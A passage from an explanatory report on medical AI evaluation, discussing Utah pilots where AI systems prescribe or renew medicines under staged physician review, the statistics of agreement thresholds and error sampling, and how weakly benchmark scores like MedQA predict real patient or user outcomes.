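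OpenAI could make the 99.6% much more informative by publishing the faulty responses with a severity rating for each. It could also have other doctors check a random sample of the approved responses against the medical literature to estimate how many faults the first doctors missed.

### Prescribing under supervision

Utah has gone further by letting AI systems prescribe to real patients while doctors gradually reduce their checks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot run by the company Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne treatments to adults. The pilot has three stages:

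1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to the patient.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the subscription starts at $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from pre-approved treatments that are applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Much of the pilot's safety comes from these limits, because the system can't prescribe a lethal dose of tablets even if it would have done so in a test.

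The stages provide less evidence about the system itself. If none of the first 100 patients had a harmful prescription, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If the next 500 had none either, that upper limit would fall to 0.5%, but for those 500 the physician sees a mistake only after the system has issued the prescription.

Rare mistakes are hard to find by sampling. ASCO AI in Oncology's account doesn't give Nolla's sample size, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that another company, Doctronic, plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase of its pilot. At that rate, a mistake affecting 1 in 1,000 patients would appear in the sample about once in every 10,000 patients, by which time about ten people would have received a wrong prescription. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal a serious problem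 sooner.

#### What agreement with a physician can show

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A third Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, uses AI to renew psychiatric medicines and has stricter published thresholds. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

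Agreement above 98% on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians agree with 97% of the time in the long run would pass this stage about one time in eight, while one with 99% agreement would fail about one time in nine. The second threshold allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. The 97% system would almost certainly fail it, but the 99% system would also fail slightly more than half the time. Nolla's 96% would probably not pass either threshold, but the comparison isn't fair, because choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an existing one.

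Physicians who review a prescription have already seen the system's choice, which can anchor their judgment and raise the agreement rate. The same can happen when clinicians review a draft answer for a test set. Asking some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the system's choice would show how much anchoring affects the rate. The review is also not fully independent, because Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot.

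#### Early results

The first official results come from Doctronic's pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Department of Commerce reports that after about three months nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident. When physicians disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. A physician still had to authorise every renewal during this period, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the system and the physician together. The department did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because most of the measurements were planned for later phases.

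Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot in April 2026, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. The state can require changes if it sees new risks.

These agreements also do not certify that the technology is safe. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), rules out any endorsement of the technology and forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, which a state cannot waive.

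### How well test scores predict results

To measure this link directly, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the success rate of the people who used that model. They found little relationship between the two. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

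The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, as some medical tests do. The simulated patients did better than real users on both measures, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict real users' success at all.

Simulated patients' scores for choosing a course of action were weakly related to real users' scores. When simulated patients did 10 points better in one scenario than in another, real users did about 2 to 3 points better. This may understate how well the simulation identifies difficult scenarios, because simulated patients were right either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people's results were less extreme. Even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios perfectly,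 a 10-point difference in its scores would have corresponded to a smaller difference among real users. Ten scenarios per model are too few to tell how well it identifies the difficult ones.

The study does not show whether models with higher scores lead to better results than models with lower scores, which is the question that matters most to a hospital. Bean and colleagues compared topics within each model, and three models are too few for a comparison between models. MedQA is also a poor stand-in for newer tests such as HealthBench or PhysicianBench. None of the studies of use described here has measured how well scores on those newer tests predict patient outcomes.

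Some results suggest that rankings on tests carry over to more realistic work. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports on a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*, in which three general models beat two specialised clinical products on MedQA. Clinicians also rated the general models' answers to real queries higher, though the comparison did not follow any patients.

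*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises another 2026 study, by Brodeur and colleagues, that used written cases and real emergency patients. On the written cases, OpenAI's o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians scored 74%. Given the records of 76 real patients, o1 reached the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1%, compared with 55.3% for the physicians. Its lead was about half as large with the real patients, but the two scores measure different things, and the smaller lead amounts to nine patients, which could be partly luck. The model worked only from text, and the study did not test what doctors would have done with its opinion.

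A direct study would randomly assign several models to clinicians in the same clinics and compare the results with the models' test scores. Comparing treatment failures would be very expensive, because detecting a difference between rates of 2.0% and 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per model, assuming results cluster by clinician as much as Agweyu and colleagues expected. Rating the clinicians' decisions would take far fewer patients, since 2,000 records were enough to show a clear difference in Kenya. Physicians could rate the medicines and referrals that patients received instead of the notes, to avoid rewarding copied text.

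Such a study would also have to be quick. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in under three months, but its results appeared almost a year later, when GPT-4o was well behind the leading models.
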